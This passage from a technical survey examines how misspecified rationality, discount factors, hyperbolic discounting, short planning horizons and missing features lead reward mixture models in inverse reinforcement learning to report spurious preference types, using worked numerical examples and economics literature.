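- If f with reward R₁ produces the same policy as g with reward R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

The last condition, which is the central one, means that a researcher who fits f to behaviour that came from g still learns a reward equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate's strict sense of "equivalent" requires two rewards to rank all policies in the same order by expected total reward, while their loose sense requires only that the rewards have the same optimal policies.

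In the strict sense, the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β and to no other error. This holds even if the true β depends on the reward, so that people who want different things also differ in how carefully they choose. In the loose sense, the model is robust whenever the demonstrator gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank policies in the same order. An error in β leaves the distance between the learned and true rewards at zero, but an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make it large.

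These results don't guarantee that a wrong β leaves the number of types unchanged, because they concern one demonstrator whose policy the researcher knows completely. A mixture works with short records from many people. The 2024 paper shows that under any continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, two rewards can be far apart and still produce almost identical policies. A very faint preference for either the café or the library leads to nearly random turns, so a small error in estimating the policy can reverse the inferred preference, even when β is right.

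Requiring f to be able to produce every policy of g also rules out the cases in which rescaling fails. If the researcher limits the weights, the assumed model may have no reward that reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. Skalse and Abate remark that what happens then depends on the algorithm. A Dirichlet process mixture can add another type.

The guarantee is even weaker for real people, because β is unlikely to be the only thing wrong with the model. Skalse and Abate (2024) cite evidence in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that human behaviour differs observably from data simulated with the standard models.

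### Twenty choices between A and B

No one seems to have fitted a Dirichlet process reward mixture to the same demonstrations at several assumed values of β, but the effect on the number of types is easy to calculate in a small example.

Each demonstrator chooses twenty times between A and B. Everyone's reward for A is 1 higher than for B and everyone has β = 1, so each choice is A with probability 0.73. The researcher assumes β = 3 and allows only three reward differences, −1 ("prefers B"), 0 ("indifferent") and 1 ("prefers A"). A difference of 1/3 would compensate for the wrong β, but it is not one of the allowed values.

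At β = 3, people who prefer A should choose it 95% of the time. Under the "prefers A" type, each choice of B has a log-likelihood 3 nats lower than a choice of A, so a few Bs make the type a bad fit. A record with sixteen As is 2.4 times as likely under "prefers A" as under "indifferent", but a record with fifteen As is eight times as likely under "indifferent" as under "prefers A". By chance alone, 34% of the demonstrators choose A at least sixteen times and fit "prefers A" better, and the other 66% fit "indifferent" better.

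The best single type is "indifferent". Adding "prefers A" with a 25% share, which is the best share, raises the log-likelihood by 0.56 nats per demonstrator. A 34% share would raise it by 0.54 nats. The best share is lower than 34% because the people with exactly sixteen As are borderline. With ten demonstrators, the average gain is 5.6 nats. The penalty for adding the type is about 2.3 nats, half for the new share and half for drawing this particular reward from three equally likely ones. A researcher with ten people would therefore probably report two types in a population where everyone wants the same thing.

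Longer records weaken this false type. Someone has to choose A more than 78.5% of the time to fit "prefers A" better than "indifferent", and everyone's true rate is 73%. With a hundred choices each, only 11% of people exceed the threshold, and with a thousand almost nobody does. Longer records had the opposite effect for the inattentive tenth at the corner, because that error was tied to particular people, whereas here the people are identical and the mixture sorts them by luck. The single type that remains is "indifferent", so the mixture finds the right number of types but assigns the wrong reward to people who choose A nearly three times as often as B. If the researcher had assumed a β below about 2.2, long records would have put everyone in "prefers A" instead.

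Assuming too low a β, by contrast, creates no extra type in this example. At β = 0.3, the model predicts that people who prefer A will choose it only 57% of the time. The demonstrators choose it more often than any of the three types predicts, so "prefers A" fits best and adding either of the other two types makes the fit worse.

A low β can merge real types. Suppose half the demonstrators prefer A by 1 and the other half are indifferent, still with β = 1. The table compares the gain from a second type in this mixed population with the gain when everyone prefers A.

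| Assumed β | Gain when everyone prefers A, in nats | Gain when half are indifferent, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.005 |
| 1 (correct) | none | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

At the correct β, a few people are enough to reveal the second type. At β = 0.3, a second type appears only with more than 900 people. That type is "prefers B", with a share of about 5%, even though nobody prefers B. It describes the indifferent people who happened to choose A least often.

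At β = 3 the mixture finds two types in both populations, so the count does not show whether the people differ. Two is the right number for the mixed population, but the mixture assigns only about 10% of people to "prefers A" when the true share is 50%.

Normalising the weights can have the same effect when rewards vary continuously, without an artificial list of three allowed rewards. Suppose people judge cafés by coffee quality and how short the walk is, and the researcher scales the two weights so that their squares add up to 1. Everyone cares about both equally, with weights of about 0.71, and has β = 1. In ten choices the cafés differ only in quality, by one unit, and in ten others only in distance, also by one unit. People choose the better café 67% of the time in both sets.

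If the researcher assumes β = 3, no reward of length one can make both preferences that weak, because reducing the weight on coffee increases the weight on walking. A mixture can avoid this constraint by dividing the population in half, with one type that cares only about coffee and another only about the walk. This pair has a log-likelihood 0.87 nats per person higher than the best single reward, though nobody in the population belongs to either type. The two false types look like an ordinary difference in taste, so a researcher would have little reason to suspect that β is wrong.

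### When β differs between people

Suppose everyone again prefers A by 1, but half are careless (β = 0.5) and half are careful (β = 3). The researcher assumes β = 1 for everyone and this time allows any reward difference.

Careless people choose A 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.5 in the model. Careful people choose it 95% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 3. With twenty choices per person, using two types instead of the best single type raises the log-likelihood by 1.17 nats per person, so ten people would usually be enough to reveal both types. Changing the assumed β rescales both differences but keeps one six times the other, and the mixture still finds two types.

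The result of Skalse and Abate holds in this example, but it has little bearing on how many types a mixture finds. The learned rewards correctly imply that everybody prefers A. They are also equivalent in the strict sense, because they differ only by a positive factor, which doesn't change how a reward ranks policies. A mixture still separates them because its likelihood depends on the rewards only through the behaviour they predict, and they predict different behaviour.

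With several features, the two types would have proportional weights, so someone who inspected them could notice that they differ only in size. Restricting the rewards removes this clue. If the researcher allows only differences of −1, 0 and 1, about half of the careless people fit "indifferent" better than "prefers A", so their inattention looks like a lack of preference.

When two types differ only in the size of their rewards, the second is spurious if the demonstrators differ only in attention, but not if they differ in strength of preference. The careful half might be people with β = 1 who care six times as much about A as the careless half do, and their choices would be exactly the same as if they were only more careful. Giving each demonstrator a separate β would merge the two types even if the difference in preference were real.

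### Scale and taste in choice models

Economists and marketing researchers have argued about this for years in their models of how people choose between products or travel routes, where the weights are called tastes and β is called scale. A mixed logit model lets the weights vary from person to person according to a distribution such as the normal. Jordan Louviere and others suggested that much of the variation estimated with these models is really variation in scale, and that people's relative tastes may be more alike than they appear.

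In 2010, Fiebig and colleagues built this idea into the generalized multinomial logit, a widely used model. In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose describe each person's weights in this model as the population average plus a personal deviation. A random scale for each person multiplies the average, and another parameter determines how much it also multiplies the deviation. Researchers usually draw the scale from a lognormal distribution, which keeps it positive, with a mean of one. Some interpret the model's estimates as separate measurements of scale and taste.

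Hess and Rose argue that this reading is mistaken. Choices depend only on the product of scale and taste, so we can learn only the distribution of that product from the data. An ordinary mixed logit already allows for differences in scale, provided that the weights can be correlated. If people differed only in scale, all the weights would rise and fall together from one person to the next, and the model would estimate a perfect correlation between them. If adding a separate random scale improves the fit, the reason may simply be that the product of two random quantities has a more flexible distribution than one alone.

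The test uses Danish data from 2004, in which 2,197 people each made up to eight choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives the log-likelihood of four models with correlated weights.

| Distribution of the weights | Without a separate scale | With a separate scale |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

Adding a parameter for scale improves the log-likelihood by 307 when the weights are normal, but by less than 3 when they are lognormal. The normal result alone would look like overwhelming evidence that scale varies, but with lognormal weights the estimated spread of the scale is not distinguishable from zero. The product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal, so a separate scale adds no flexibility to the lognormal model. Hess and Rose attribute the small remaining difference to simulation error.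 The lognormal model without a separate scale also fits better than the normal model with one.

This strongly demonstrates that a better fit does not prove that scale varies. It does not show that scale is constant, and Hess and Rose don't claim that it is. The lognormal model could describe a population with large, small or no differences in scale.

The data can still rule out the idea that people differ only in scale. In the lognormal model without a separate scale, the implied correlation between the logarithms of the time and cost weights is about 0.75. If only scale varied, it would be 1, so people must also differ in how they trade time against money. When Hess and Rose let only scale vary, the model fit much worse than the one with lognormal weights. The estimated value of an hour's travel time also fell to 8.65 kroner, from 37.91 in a model where everyone has the same weights and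 scale.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, similarly find that mixed logit allows for every form of correlation between weights, including correlation due to scale, and that the generalized multinomial logit is a restricted version of it.

A Dirichlet process mixture can approximate almost any distribution of weights across people, so it can absorb differences in scale, as mixed logit can. This flexibility helps with predicting choices, but it is a problem for counting types because the mixture represents differences in scale by adding types, whereas mixed logit changes the shape of a continuous distribution.

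Hess and Rose think researchers can still learn about scale by linking it to something they measure about the person or the choice task, or by adding a second source of evidence, such as how engaged people were with a survey. Researchers can also use a model in which utility is not linear in the weights, although few have done so. Even then, Hess and Rose warn, an estimate of scale may partly reflect something else.

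### Spurious classes in the Rasch model

The closest experiment on the number of types comes from educational testing. In the Rasch model, the log odds that a student answers an item correctly equal the student's ability minus the item's difficulty. A mixture Rasch model sorts students into latent classes, which are unobserved groups, and gives each class its own item difficulties. Researchers use it to find students who approach a test differently, for instance by using another strategy.

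The Rasch model assumes that all items have the same discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The two-parameter logistic model instead gives each item its own discrimination, which multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty. Discrimination has the same place in this formula as β in the choice formula.

In *Spurious Latent Classes in the Mixture Rasch Model*, Alexeev, Templin and Cohen (2011) applied a mixture Rasch model to a statewide test whose items fitted a more complex one-class model. The results made them suspect that using the wrong model had produced some of the classes. They then simulated students from a single class with the two-parameter model, and the mixture Rasch model needed more than one class to fit the data.

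For example, suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, while the Rasch model assumes a discrimination of 1. A student with ability 1 has log odds of 2 on this item, which the Rasch model can match only if the difficulty is −1. A student with ability −1 has log odds of −2, which requires a difficulty of +1. The model can fit both students by putting them in separate classes, one of abler students who find the item easy and one of weaker students who find it hard. If every item had a discrimination of 2, one class would be enough, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties would absorb the error.

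Kuang describes the design second-hand in *xiaoxue‘s review*, a student's summary of the paper. By this account, the first simulation used tests of 10 or 30 items and samples of 600, 1,500 or 3,000 students, and even a moderate spread in discrimination required more than one class. A second simulation used samples of 4,000 to 8,000 and 30 items, one to ten of which violated the Rasch assumption. The closer those items' discrimination was to the assumed value, the more of them it took to produce a second class.

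The experiment supports the general point that a mixture can turn unequal noise into extra groups, but it applies only imperfectly to reward types. Discrimination varies between items, so the nearest equivalent is a β that varies between situations, as when people choose a flat carefully and a lunch carelessly. The false classes also depend on real differences in ability, which a Rasch class allows among its students. Everyone in a reward type has the same reward, and the simplest reward mixtures have no parameter for comparable differences within a type.

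## What does a wrong discount factor do?

An observer who assumes the wrong β for everybody can often make up for it by rescaling the reward weights. A wrong discount factor is harder to correct, because γ scales each reward by an amount that depends on its delay. If people have γ = 0.8 and the observer assumes 0.95, the observer overestimates the present value of a reward one step away by 19% and of a reward six steps away by 180%, so no single rescaling of the weights can correct both errors.

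### Potential shaping

Suppose a walker can reach a square directly or through a side street. We change his reward function by adding 9.5 for entering the side street and subtracting 10 for leaving it. The loss comes one step after the gain, so he discounts it by γ. If his γ is 0.95, the loss counts for 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, so the two changes cancel and he behaves as before. If his γ is 0.8, the loss counts for only 8, and the side street becomes more attractive by 1.5.

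This kind of change is called potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, Φ is 10 in the side street and zero elsewhere. Along any route, the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so every action there gains or loses the same amount. Optimal and Boltzmann agents respond only to differences between actions, so shaping with their own γ never changes what they do.

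The cancellation fails at any other γ. In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate use this to prove that a behavioural model is not robust if the researcher's γ differs at all from the demonstrator's. The theorem applies to every behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping, and to every environment in which actions have some influence on what happens next.

Skalse and Abate call a model robust up to ε if the learned reward always lies within ε of the true one. A model with a wrong γ is not robust for any ε below 0.5. To measure the distance between two rewards, they remove the parts that cannot affect behaviour, scale what is left of each to length one, and halve the distance between the results. The largest possible distance is 1, which means that the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is a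 large error, but Skalse and Abate are wrong to describe such rewards as nearly orthogonal, because orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart by their formula.

The proof uses a reward R that is pure shaping, such as 9.5 for entering the side street and −10 for leaving it. At γ = 0.95, neither R nor its opposite, −R, affects behaviour. At γ = 0.8, R and −R rank policies in opposite orders and are therefore a distance of 1 apart. Suppose the demonstrators have γ = 0.95 but the researcher assumes 0.8. Demonstrators with rewards R and −R behave identically, so the researcher has to infer the same reward for both. If the researcher also measures distance at 0.8, no reward can be closer than 0.5 to both R and −R. If the researcher measures distance at 0.95, the problem lies in the assumed model instead, because it cannot distinguish a reward that is pure shaping at 0.8 from its opposite.

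This is a worst-case result, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to prove it. The harm in practice depends on how large the shaping must be. Its effect on an agent with a different γ is the potential times the difference between the two discount factors. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the potential must be a hundred times as large as the preference it reverses. A base measure that keeps the weights near zero makes such rewards extremely improbable, so a tiny error in γ should usually do little harm to a mixture.

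Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid the theorem, provided the set still contains the true reward. But this can create a different problem for anyone counting types.

### Two distances to the same goal

Suppose a small goal worth 1 lies one step away. A large goal worth 2 lies three steps away for half the demonstrators and six steps away for the other half. Everyone has γ = 0.8 and β = 5, and each person chooses between the goals twenty times from the same starting point.

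The discounted value of a goal d steps away is its value times γᵈ. For the first group, the large goal has a discounted value of 2 × 0.8³, or 1.02, compared with 0.80 for the small goal, and they choose the large goal 75% of the time. For the second group, the large goal's discounted value is only 0.52, and they choose it 20% of the time.

The observer knows β but assumes γ = 0.95. It fixes the small goal's value at 1 and estimates only the large goal's value, w. Matching the first group's true difference of 0.224 requires 0.95³ × w − 0.95 = 0.224, which gives w = 1.37. The same calculation for the second group gives w = 0.92. The observer therefore infers one type that values the large goal more than the small one and another that values it less, although all the demonstrators value the large goal twice as much.

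The best single value, 1.18, fits neither group. It predicts that the groups choose the large goal 58% and 40% of the time. Using two types instead raises the log-likelihood by about 0.95 nats per person, so ten people would usually be enough to produce a mixture that shows a disagreement that does not exist.

These types reflect where people were standing when the observer recorded them. If each person makes ten choices from each distance and the clustering unit is the person, every record contains the same mix of situations. A second type then does not improve the fit, so the mixture keeps the single value of 1.18, which still fits badly. If the unit is instead a session of twenty choices from one place, the false types reappear.

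The false types also disappear if the observer estimates the values of both goals. With the small goal worth 3.45 and the large one worth 4.09, the model with γ = 0.95 reproduces both groups exactly. The mixture then finds one type, which is the right number, but it estimates that the large goal is worth only 18% more than the small one.

Each pair of distances puts one condition on the two values, and two free values can usually satisfy two conditions. A third group adds a condition that they may not satisfy. Suppose its members start six steps from the small goal and eleven from the large one, five steps farther from both than the second group. At γ = 0.8, the extra distance shrinks the difference between the goals' discounted values to 33% of its size for the second group, and the third group chooses the large goal 39% of the time. At γ = 0.95, the difference shrinks only to 77%, and the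 reward fitted to the other two groups predicts 26%.

In general, a single reward fails to fit all the demonstrators only when there are more distinct pairs of distances to the goals than free weights. The exception is a pair that moves both goals back by the same number of steps. It conflicts with the original pair whatever values the observer chooses, because the assumed γ alone determines how much the difference between the goals' discounted values shrinks. The risk of false types is greatest when the reward has few features and people start from many places. Adding free weights helps prevent false types but makes it easier for the reward inferred for each type to be wrong.

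### Why the data may not reveal γ

An obvious remedy is to estimate γ together with the types. Economists have worked on the same problem in dynamic discrete choice models, where people choose repeatedly and each choice affects their later options. Random shocks to utility in these models produce the same kind of choice probabilities as the softmax formula.

Without further restrictions, choices contain no information about the discount factor γ. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, credit this result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). For any 0 ≤ γ < 1, some set of utilities reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, and that set is unique once the researcher fixes the utility of one reference option.

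The choice probabilities determine how much better each action is than the reference option, counting both its immediate utility and the future that follows. For any γ, the researcher can calculate how much of this difference comes from the future and attribute the rest to immediate utility. Changing γ changes this division but not the total, and the choices depend only on the total.

The two goals behave the same way when both values are free. Every row of this table gives exactly the same choice probabilities for the groups at three and six steps.

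| Assumed γ | Small goal | Large goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.57 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| 0.95 | 3.45 | 4.09 |
| 0.99 | 16.77 | 17.34 |

If a sampler draws γ along with the rewards, any difference in posterior probability among these rows comes from the priors. Under a standard normal base measure, the log density of the last row is nearly 290 nats below that of the correct one, only because its numbers are large. This gap would look like strong evidence against patience, even though the choices contribute nothing to it.

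According to Abbring and Daljord, researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95 or assume a convenient form for utility. Katupilla and Lakshminath did the same in their reward mixture.

To learn γ from choices, a researcher needs something that changes the future without changing immediate utility. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. One example from Abbring and Daljord is American patients whose insurance had them pay 25% of their drug costs until their yearly spending reached $2,510, then the full cost over the next range of spending. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching the threshold. A forward-looking patient nearing it late in the year cuts back beforehand, even though the price they pay has not yet changed.

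Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set, apart from values very close to 1, but not always to a single value. In one of their numerical examples, both 0.34 and 0.95 fit. A low discount factor can produce the same response as a high one if there is more variation in the future to respond to.

Similarly, with the two goals, a γ of about 0.29 and a large goal worth about 21.4 fit both groups as well as the correct row of the table does, even when the small goal is fixed at 1. At these two distances, an extremely impatient person who values the large goal very highly behaves exactly like a fairly patient person who values it at 2. Recording choices at one more distance would separate them.

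Assumptions about the form of utility can also help identify γ. Abbring and Daljord cite a proof by Komarova and colleagues that γ is identified when utility has a known parametric form, such as a reward that is linear in a few features. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, notes that applied studies often combine such assumptions with an exclusion restriction. A reward mixture can therefore estimate γ, but the estimate depends on the choice of features and the assumed noise distribution. Norets and Tang found that γ is known only up to a set of values if the distribution of the random shocks may differ from the assumed one.

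Extra types make the estimate even harder, because they hide evidence that γ is wrong. With the small goal fixed at 1, a single reward at γ = 0.95 fits 1.57 nats per person worse than the truth. Two types reduce the gap to 0.62 nats, hiding about 60% of the evidence. The remaining gap comes from the link between type and distance, which the mixture does not represent. With enough people, the data would still favor the correct γ and a single type.

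A sampler might not reach that solution, however. Once it has put the two groups in separate types, each type can match its own members at any γ by adjusting its value for the large goal. If the sampler updates γ and the rewards while keeping the grouping fixed, moving γ away from 0.95 does not raise the likelihood. The sampler has to change γ and merge the types in the same move, which the usual samplers for reward mixtures do not attempt.

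A shared γ also cannot represent people who differ in patience. Suppose everyone values the small goal at 1 and the large goal at 2, and is one step from the small goal and three from the large one. With β = 5, people with γ = 0.9 choose the large goal 94% of the time, and people with γ = 0.6 choose it 30% of the time. A mixture with one γ for everybody will find two types, however well it estimates that γ. Whether the second type is spurious depends on whether impatience is part of what a person wants or a failure to pursue it, which we cannot determine from the choices.

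### Discounting that no γ can describe

So far everyone has discounted exponentially, with a constant γ. There is considerable evidence from behavioural science that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. With k = 1, a goal worth 1 at one step has a discounted value of 0.50, and a goal worth 2 at four steps has a discounted value of 0.40, so a person prefers the smaller goal. If both goals are five steps farther away, the values are 0.14 and 0.20, and the person prefers the larger one. Under exponential discounting, the extra distance multiplies both values by γ⁵, so their order can't change. A mixture that assumes exponential discounting therefore needs two types if the data include some people near the goals and others far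 away, even if it estimates γ and the values of both goals freely.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example about a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30, and going home has 0. Before buying, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, exercise is the immediate next step, so the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home.

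What this person does depends on how he handles the conflict:

- A resolute agent keeps to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that he would go home and does not buy the membership.

The three agents have the same reward and the same discount function. If they rarely make mistakes, an exponential model needs three different rewards to explain their behavior. The resolute agent appears to want the benefits of exercise, and the sophisticated agent appears to think they aren't worth the effort. The naive agent appears to enjoy owning a gym membership, because under exponential discounting nobody would knowingly pay for one and then leave unless buying it were rewarding in itself. A mixture model could easily put the three agents in separate groups, as if their tastes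 differed.

Skalse and Abate prove that using the correct discount function has limits too. In nearly all environments where every episode ends, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour under the person's true discounting but different behaviour under exponential discounting. This holds whenever the two discount functions give different relative weight to the first step of delay. A researcher who models hyperbolic discounting correctly can avoid the false types but still can't tell what the same person would do if he discounted consistently. Skalse and Abate do not study mixtures, and they leave the case of a wrongly assumed discount function to later work.

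Estimating the discount function also requires more data than estimating a single γ. A common model of present bias has two parameters, one for ordinary discounting and another for the extra weight on the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

### Short-sighted planners

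Some people plan only a few steps ahead. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated such planners and several other kinds of irrational planner, and measured how well an observer could infer their rewards. They represented short-sightedness both by lowering γ and by having the planner count rewards only up to a horizon of h steps.

Most of the tests used twenty randomly generated environments with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gives 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues recorded trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the posterior exactly, without sampling error. They measured log loss, the average negative log-probability that the posterior gives to the true reward. An observer who considered all 64 reward functions equally likely would have a log loss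 of 4.16 nats.

When the observer treated the planners as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the results were much worse than with the correct model. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep the prior. This can happen because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, and the wrong model gave high probability to rewards that the planner did not have. Using the wrong model also made far more difference to the results than the kind of irrationality did when the observer modelled it correctly.

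A five-by-five grid with two rewarded cells shows how the mistake arises. A planner with a horizon of four steps or fewer starts near the lower reward and heads for it, because the upper one is beyond its horizon. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take that route only if the lower reward were not much smaller than the upper one, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards differ in this way. Chan and colleagues considered one planner at a time. Given many planners, some starting near the lower reward and others near the upper one, a mixture could sort them into two types that favour different rewards, much as it did with the two distances.

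Short-sighted demonstrators can also show real differences in reward that would be hidden if they planned well. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, Chan and colleagues varied the planning horizon and gave the observer the correct model.

| Horizon | Log loss, in nats | Information gained, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

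With a horizon of 7, drivers merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. With a horizon of 3, drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged normally. The observer then gained about log 2 of information, enough to divide the four rewards into two groups. A mixture model would be unlikely to find more than one type among the drivers who planned farthest ahead, even if all four rewards were present.

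The observer avoided most of the harm even with an inexact model of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who assumed a low γ for a planner with a fixed horizon, or a fixed horizon for a planner with a low γ, did significantly better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. This is consistent with the theorem that no error in γ is safe, because the theorem allows any reward function, while the observer here had only 64 rewards to choose from. That leaves little room for the large, cancelling rewards on which the theorem's proof depends.

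## What do missing or wrong features do?

Even an observer with the right β and γ can explain choices only by the features on the list. The list may leave out something people care about, it may include a feature the observer measures wrongly, or the features may be right but the reward may not be linear in them. Each fault can make people who want the same thing look as if they disagree.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats an incomplete feature list as a separate problem, in which the learner has to find the missing features as well as the reward. Choi and Kim's mixture and the version by Katupilla and Lakshminath both use one feature list for all demonstrators and let only the weights differ between types, and neither includes a search for missing features.

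### One reward that looks like two

Suppose everyone values a saved minute at +1 and a unit of noise at −1, and has β = 1. Each person chooses twenty times between a quiet route and one that is a minute shorter. For half the people, the shorter route is also quiet, so it is better by 1 and they take it 73% of the time. For the other half, it has two units of noise, so it is worse by 1 and they take it 27% of the time.

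The observer knows the travel times but has no record of noise. The first group's choices imply a weight of +1 on a saved minute, and the second group's imply −1. A single type would need a weight of zero and would predict 50% for everyone. Using two types instead raises the log-likelihood by 1.56 nats per person, so ten people would usually be enough for the mixture to infer one type that likes saving time and another that likes wasting it.

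The inferred time weight is the true weight plus the noise weight times the noise per minute saved. For the second group, this is 1 − 2 = −1. If the short route carried half a unit of noise per minute saved for everybody, everybody's inferred weight would be 0.5 and the mixture would find one type. If the noise differed from street to street, the inferred weight would differ too, and the mixture could keep adding types as the number of people grew.

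### Variation between people and within them

Suppose that everyone finds the short route quiet on exactly ten of the twenty mornings and noisy on the other ten. People then take it half the time on average. A single type with a time weight of zero fits as well as any mixture, because their records, like those of the people who alternated between the café and the library, vary too little for a second type to help. The fitted model has the right number of types, but its time weight implies that nobody cares about time.

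The table shows what happens in between.

| Quiet mornings out of twenty, in each group | Gain from a second type, in nats per person | Inferred time weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 1.56 | +1 and −1 |
| 15 and 5 | 0.14 | +0.45 and −0.45 |
| 12 and 8 | none | 0 |
| 10 and 10 | none | 0 |

In this example, a second type improves the fit only if the groups' shares of quiet mornings differ by more than 1/√n, where n is the number of choices per person. This threshold is 22 percentage points for twenty choices and 10 points for a hundred. It assumes that everyone in a group has the same number of quiet mornings. If chance determines whether each morning is quiet, a second type improves the fit for any lasting difference between the groups, given enough data.

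A missing feature therefore splits people when it varies more between clustering units than within them. Changing the unit can change the result, as it did with the two distances to a goal. Suppose couriers each make ten choices on a quiet Sunday and ten on a noisy Monday. If the unit is the courier, the mixture finds one type. If the unit is the day, adding a second type gains 0.57 nats per day, and every courier belongs to a time-saving type on Sunday and a time-wasting type on Monday. If the unit is a single choice, the mixture again finds one type, because one choice is too little data to reveal a group.

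Choi and Kim's method groups whole trajectories, as does Katupilla and Lakshminath's. A trajectory often takes place under one set of conditions, such as one day's weather or traffic, so unrecorded conditions are likely to vary mostly between trajectories. False types appear most easily when conditions vary this way.

Real choices vary both between people and within the same person. *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) describes context as changing from person to person and from one choice to the next. It cites evidence that most of the variation in preferences lies between people, though allowing for variation within a person can further improve a model's fit. Some of the variation between people could come from circumstances that the researchers did not record.

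### Missing blood pressure

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic hypothetical example, based on medical records. Doctors give Treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and Treatment B to everyone else. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure, but the data set omits it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer that B has the higher reward and that a quarter of the doctors are making mistakes.

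A mixture could reach two other conclusions. If it clusters doctors and they all see similar patients, it would find one type that moderately prefers B. If it clusters patient records and each contains several decisions, it would find two types of decision-maker, one that wants A and one that wants B, even though all the doctors want the same thing.

Benac and colleagues keep one reward for everybody and ask how much missing information would make the decisions look nearly optimal. Their method fits the shared reward to the recorded data, freezes it, and then gives each trajectory its own correction. Each correction is made of small local bumps in the reward for each action, with a penalty on their total size. A large correction suggests that the data set lacks something the doctors knew. They report that the corrections separated trajectories by hidden context in experiments with navigation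 tasks, a cancer simulator and intensive-care records.

Benac and colleagues contrast their approach with methods that infer several rewards, including Choi and Kim's. The approaches differ mostly in interpretation. A correction enters the model as extra reward, so trajectories with two distinct corrections are just as consistent with two reward types. Benac and colleagues can call the corrections missing information only because they assume that the experts share a reward and act nearly optimally. That assumption is reasonable for doctors choosing between two standard treatments, but in a study of whether people's values differ, it would presuppose the answer.

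### Wrong measurements and nonlinear rewards

If a map understates the time saved by the same factor for everyone, a larger time weight compensates, much as it does for a wrong β. An error that differs between groups can produce false types. Suppose the map shows a saving of one minute for everybody, but half the people actually save three. With no noise on either route, the people who save three minutes take the short route 95% of the time, and the others take it 73% of the time. The mixture infers time weights of 3 and 1, which wrongly implies that the first group is in more of a hurry. If the error instead varies at random from one choice to the next, it mostly pulls everyone's inferred weight toward zero without dividing people into groups.

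A mistake about the available options can have a similar effect. If the short route is closed to some people and the observer doesn't know, those people will appear to dislike it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a mistaken set of options can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

Nonlinear rewards cause false types even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose everyone likes a room to be 20 degrees and loses 1 unit of reward for each degree above or below that. Someone in an 18-degree room can gain 1 unit by turning the heating up a degree, and does so 73% of the time. Someone in a 22-degree room would lose 1 unit by doing the same, and does so only 27% of the time. If the model's reward is linear in temperature, the first person seems to like warmth and the second cold.

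Adding the distance from 20 degrees as a feature fixes the model. Any nonlinear reward is linear in some longer list of features, so a nonlinear reward amounts to a missing feature that the observer could have calculated from the data. Bighashdel and colleagues drop the linearity assumption by modeling each reward with a neural network, which could learn that people prefer 20 degrees. But a network cannot learn how much people dislike noise if its inputs carry no information about noise.

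### Low β as a warning

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, detect missing features by inferring β together with the reward weights instead of fixing it. They keep the weight vector at length one because longer weights could otherwise have the same effect as a higher β. If some reward explains a demonstration well, the posterior favours that reward with a high β. If none does, β must be low for every reward, so the person appears to act almost at random.

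Bobu and colleagues ran their test on a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided it by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model used three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. They computed the posterior over 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and used 1,500 sampled trajectories to approximate the normalising constant.

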